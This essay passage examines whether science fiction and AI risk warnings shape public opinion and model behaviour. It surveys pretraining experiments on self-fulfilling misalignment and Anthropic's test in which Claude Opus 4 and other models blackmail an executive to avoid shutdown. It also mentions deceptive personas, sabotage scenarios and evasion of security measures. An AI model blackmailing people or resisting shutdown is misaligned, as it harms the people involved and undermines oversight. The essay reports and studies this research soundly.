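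People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whatever they had read. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Hoes had just found that warnings of catastrophe did not distract people from present harms, but she still contrasted those harms with "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the finding but called her phrase "totally inappropriate".

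The experiments answer only part of Hermann's argument. Participants read news items, not fiction, and gave their opinions straight afterwards. They didn't have to divide a budget or choose what a newspaper would cover. Testing the rest of the argument would mean studying those decisions directly, perhaps by comparing what parliamentary committees discussed before and after a well-publicised warning. Biden's order addressed both concerns, but it can't show how officials would have used their time if they had addressed only one.

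Talk of extinction may have a different weakness, that it doesn't get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, conclude that it hasn't produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect a story about the end of humanity to their own lives. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because someone can raise a rating by a quarter of a point and still do nothing. The tests took place before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have made the danger easier to picture.

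### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns about AI himself but has argued against discussing it in religious or science fiction language. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he says he is often put off by public figures who talk about the world after AGI as if they had to bring it about alone, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms, or companies as shaping the world by themselves. He also wants to avoid talking about uploaded minds and space exploration, even where they are possible. He says such talk makes the subject seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future people should want.

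Amodei asks readers to picture "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" instead of a god. The country consists of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The comparison makes it easier to think about limits. Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and a country of geniuses would still have to wait for cells to grow in a dish and couldn't predict a chaotic system much further ahead than we can.

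In his next long essay, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei writes that his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. That power would bring it closer to a machine god than its name suggests.

That essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, extends his objection from prophets of salvation to prophets of doom. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2026 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

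Amodei gives no evidence that the language caused the backlash, and he supplies a rival explanation. Near the end, he writes that there is so much money in AI, trillions of dollars a year, that even the simplest restrictions are hard to pass. Politicians might have lost interest in the risks for that reason even if everyone had described them soberly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur and trying to look like the sensible middle. Amodei distinguishes the people he means from others who have thought soberly about the risks for years. But he defines doomerism partly as thinking about AI in a "quasi-religious way", and a reader who already agrees with Cegłowski could easily apply that to anyone worried about AI, including Amodei.

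Amodei draws on fiction too. His 2024 essay takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan in which people go back to living among the animals while kindly machines watch over them all. His 2026 essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He titled the section about AI systems that might turn against people "I'm sorry, Dave", HAL's words to Bowman, without explaining where they came from.

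## When AI systems are trained on stories about AI

HAL's words to Bowman are almost certainly in the text that Anthropic and other companies use to train their models, along with thousands of other stories, articles and arguments about machines that turn against people. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from this text how AIs behave and then do the same. They can test this more directly than anyone has tested the effect of films on people, because researchers who train a model can choose all of its text, while psychologists can't control which films their volunteers watched as children.

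### How a warning could come true

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To predict how a story continues, it has to learn how different kinds of character, such as misers and detectives, usually behave. If the text contains many AI characters that lie or resist being switched off, the model learns to expect that behaviour from an AI.

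The company then trains the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant, mostly with examples of good behaviour. In situations those examples don't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in similar situations. If so, stories and warnings about AIs that misbehave can help make a real one misbehave. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

A small experiment shows that a model can act on a mere description of itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers trained on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

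Something similar happened by accident while Anthropic was training Claude 4. The model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because transcripts from that research were public and had ended up in the training data. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

Alexander Turner, who studies the problem at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical", although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He finds it suspicious that so much of the misbehaviour seen in models matches what researchers had predicted online. The match could also mean that the researchers predicted correctly, or that they find only what they look for.

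### Changing what a model learns about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), making it much smaller than the models behind today's leading chatbots. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

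The researchers trained one model on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI. The list covered research as well as fictional villains like HAL, and it flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The documents took forms such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

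The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, the scenario about the fictional company OpenBrain. In it, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own.

The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the models had learned anything more general. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the result after the researchers trained the models as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

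| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Questions with matching documents, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

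The drop from 45% to 31% is the best evidence so far that ordinary writing about AI makes a model more likely to choose badly. The gap was even wider on the held-out questions, but it shrank to six points after assistant training. Part of the gap may also come from models favouring answers because of their position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. The model trained on ordinary text favoured one position most strongly, which would pull its score towards 50% whatever it had learned about AI.

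The results for misbehaving AIs are harder to interpret. When the researchers spread the bad examples throughout training, the rate rose by six points on the questions that the documents covered, but not on the others. After assistant training, this model did better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many examples of bad behaviour early in training may be easier to train out of it, perhaps because it can tell good behaviour from bad.

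When the researchers instead added a tenth as much of this text at the very end of pretraining, the model chose badly far more often on both sets of questions, and some of the effect persisted after assistant training. Text about misbehaving AIs can therefore do lasting harm, but its effect depends heavily on when it appears in training. Tice and colleagues say they can't clearly explain several of these patterns. They also trained each model only once, because a run takes about 20,000 hours of processor time, so nobody knows how much two runs on the same text would differ.

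The good examples had by far the largest effect. The result for the questions in the first column is less surprising than it looks, because for each question the researchers had written about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and got it right. The 6% on the held-out questions is more impressive, although those questions came from textbooks about the same kinds of danger.

All of this evidence comes from small models that choose between two written answers. A model that picks the right answer might still act differently when it has real tools and a long task.

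### Huckleberry Finn and his AI companion

The main experiment mixed fiction with articles and papers, so it can't show what fiction did by itself. In a smaller test, Tice and colleagues tried stories alone. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include friendly AIs, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also tried a collection of nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous character.

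Both sets of stories were much less effective than the documents in the main experiment. The researchers offer two explanations. Most of a novel describes scenery, plot and other people, so a model learns less about AI from each page. The events in the stories, such as a raft trip on the Mississippi, are also very different from the situations in the questions, which involve deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown.

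Frightening stories might have a stronger effect than friendly ones because they often concern deception and shutdown, but the study did not test them separately. If fiction generally contains little information about AI for its length, though, research papers and blog posts about dangerous AI may influence a model more per word than *Colossus* does.

### Kyle Johnson's affair

The most famous claim about science fiction and real AI comes from a test of Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. Fortune (2025) described an early version of the test, in which Anthropic gave the model access to an invented company's email. The emails showed that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair.

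In a later version, the man is an executive called Kyle Johnson who is about to shut the system down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80% of runs. Researchers set a trap by giving the models a goal, a threat and a secret, so these figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone outside the test. Anthropic says it hasn't seen blackmail in ordinary use.

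On 8 May 2026, Anthropic published an explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes:

- The training that was supposed to make Claude behave well might have rewarded this behaviour by mistake.
- Claude might have picked it up from other training, such as practice at difficult tasks.
- The safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

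The researchers concluded that gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model was working alone and sending emails. If other parts of the training had encouraged blackmail, it should have become more common as that training continued, but the models' behaviour kept improving.

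A test that varied the AI's name supports this. In another scenario, where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a different name than when it was called Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often even as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story. They think it draws on its safety training if the AI is called Claude, and otherwise relies more on its expectations of AIs in general.

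They then tried to change those expectations by training models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave, and on stories about AIs that act admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they weren't about blackmail. An earlier experiment that used only stories also reduced misbehaviour, so the fiction evidently contributed to the drop.

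This seems to conflict with the poor results for Huckleberry Finn, but Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasons and inner state as well as its actions, and the models were much more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what a story needs to have this effect.

### From "most likely" to a headline

In Anthropic's report, Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, where many AIs behave worse than Anthropic would like. They didn't test this. The obvious test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text includes science fiction, give both the same safety training and then run the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues' filter came closest to this, but it removed almost everything about AI, including news and research.

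The success of the good stories doesn't show that stories caused the misbehaviour either, because a remedy can work without revealing what caused the problem. Anthropic had even better results when it trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, with no stories about AI. Claude's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%.

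In its post on the social network X announcing the work, Anthropic dropped the words "most likely" but still introduced its explanation with "We believe". The post also blamed a broader range of text than fiction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes it as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a category that includes forum posts and safety research as well as novels.

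Three days after the report came out, The Next Web ran a headline saying that Claude learned to blackmail "by reading stories about evil AI". Euronews published Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Both headlines began with "Anthropic says", which is accurate enough, but a reader would take the explanation as a discovery about fiction rather than a guess. The Next Web concedes later in its article that the explanation may be incomplete.

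On 3 October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail. According to the correction, Anthropic's researchers favoured gaps in safety training as the explanation and never isolated novels or online writers as the source.

Anthropic reports that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this test, but Silicon Canals noted that the pretraining data for some of them may have included descriptions of the test. Anthropic had also trained two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like it. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmails anyone but still misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

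### The other explanation for blackmail

A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article disagrees that stories about AI cause AIs to behave badly. The writer thinks AIs behave badly in both fiction and reality for the reason Omohundro gave, which is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. That reason would apply even to a model trained on no stories about AI.

Claude's written reasoning in the test fits the writer's view. In one run, where its goal was to serve American interests, Claude reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". But the same reasoning also fits Anthropic's view, because HAL gives Bowman nearly the same reason in *2001*. A model could have worked out the argument or copied it, and its words don't show which it did.

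Researchers could learn more by replacing the AI in the scenario with a human clerk whom Kyle Johnson is about to fire, and having the model play the clerk. If the clerk blackmailed Kyle as often as the AI does, stories about AI would be an unlikely explanation, because the model could have learned blackmail from the many accounts of human blackmailers on the web.

Models also learn from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice, none of which included an AI. In 100 of the stories, somebody insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite.

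The researchers also tested which characters influence a model most. They trained a model on stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees, and dismissive characters had another. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about half of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. When the researchers told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

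If the same holds for novels and films, fictional computers that resemble assistants are more worrying than the most monstrous ones. AM is nothing like a polite assistant, so an assistant may pick up little from it. It may pick up more from HAL, which is courteous and useful until the crew think of disconnecting it, or from Williamson's humanoids, which want only to serve. This is speculation, because the experiments used short, artificial stories at the end of training, where they have much more influence than a novel in the pretraining text.

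None of these studies tested stories about machine gods. Kyle Johnson couldn't switch off a machine god, so it would have no need to blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues came closest when they generated some of their good stories with an instruction that asked for fiction about "superintelligent AI" that follows Claude's constitution. The machines in those stories presumably accepted human oversight, so they would be superintelligent but not gods.

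### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Some readers told the AI Futures Project that its scenario *AI 2027* might help cause an AI takeover by describing one. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It thinks pretraining has much less influence on an AI's values than the training that follows, and points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. It expects the later stages to matter even more in future, as models spend more of their training on hard problems and learn to pursue success.

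They also call anything they write "a drop in the ocean". The figures from Tice and colleagues, whose study came later, suggest that this is right. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens. The researchers added 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AIs throughout training, which is as much text as

5,500,000,000 ÷ 130,000 ≈ 42,000 novels,

and even that had only a modest effect. No writer has that much influence on a small model, let alone on a large one with far more training text.

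Thousands of writers together might influence how a model behaves, even if no single writer does. But asking them all to stop writing warnings about AI would be impractical, and people would lose something useful. Even if the warnings are bad for models, people can't prepare for a danger that nobody describes. Developers can much more easily leave the warnings out of the training data, while everybody else remains free to read them. Developers also decide what a model sees last in training, when a bad influence seems to do the most damage.

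The AI Futures Project adds that if a superintelligence's behaviour depended on odd details of its training text, its developers would already have failed. It compares this situation to being locked in a self-driving car that picks its destination based on everything ever written and begging people not to mention Death Valley.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Developers could filter out text about misbehaving AIs, label it as bad so that the model learns to treat it differently, or add text about AIs that behave well. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Doing both reduced bad choices on the held-out questions only slightly further, to 4%. The good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

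A likely reason is that a model trained without text about AI has no examples of how an AI should handle a dangerous choice. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers doing the wrong thing and decides against it. A story in which the AI is never tempted to do wrong wouldn't help much.

Filtering may still be worthwhile for some material. Alek Westover, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for removing discussions of the security measures developers use to catch a misbehaving AI from training data. An AI that had to work out for itself how to get round them would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught. This is a good reason to keep technical details out, but it hardly applies to most science fiction, which seldom describes real security measures.

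Good examples have limits too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a Charter, a set of rules for choosing which trading ship to send on a voyage. They then gave it 8,192 practice cases in which following the Charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the practice cases (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time.

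This weakness could also limit the harm from bad stories. When Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents in favour of profit instead, a similarly small number of Charter cases cut its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. If a few examples late in training can do this, developers should be able to undo much of what a model has learned from science fiction. But they would need to know which situations to cover, and Anthropic hadn't covered the one in the blackmail test.

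The benefits of Anthropic's documents and stories were more durable, surviving the further training it tried. But that training was meant to make the model behave well, so it didn't work against those benefits as the profit cases did. Baines and colleagues also say that their methods may differ from those that leading companies use in private.

In the experiment, the model that had stopped following the Charter described and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as the model that still followed it. This makes it harder to tell from conversation whether the good examples have worked.
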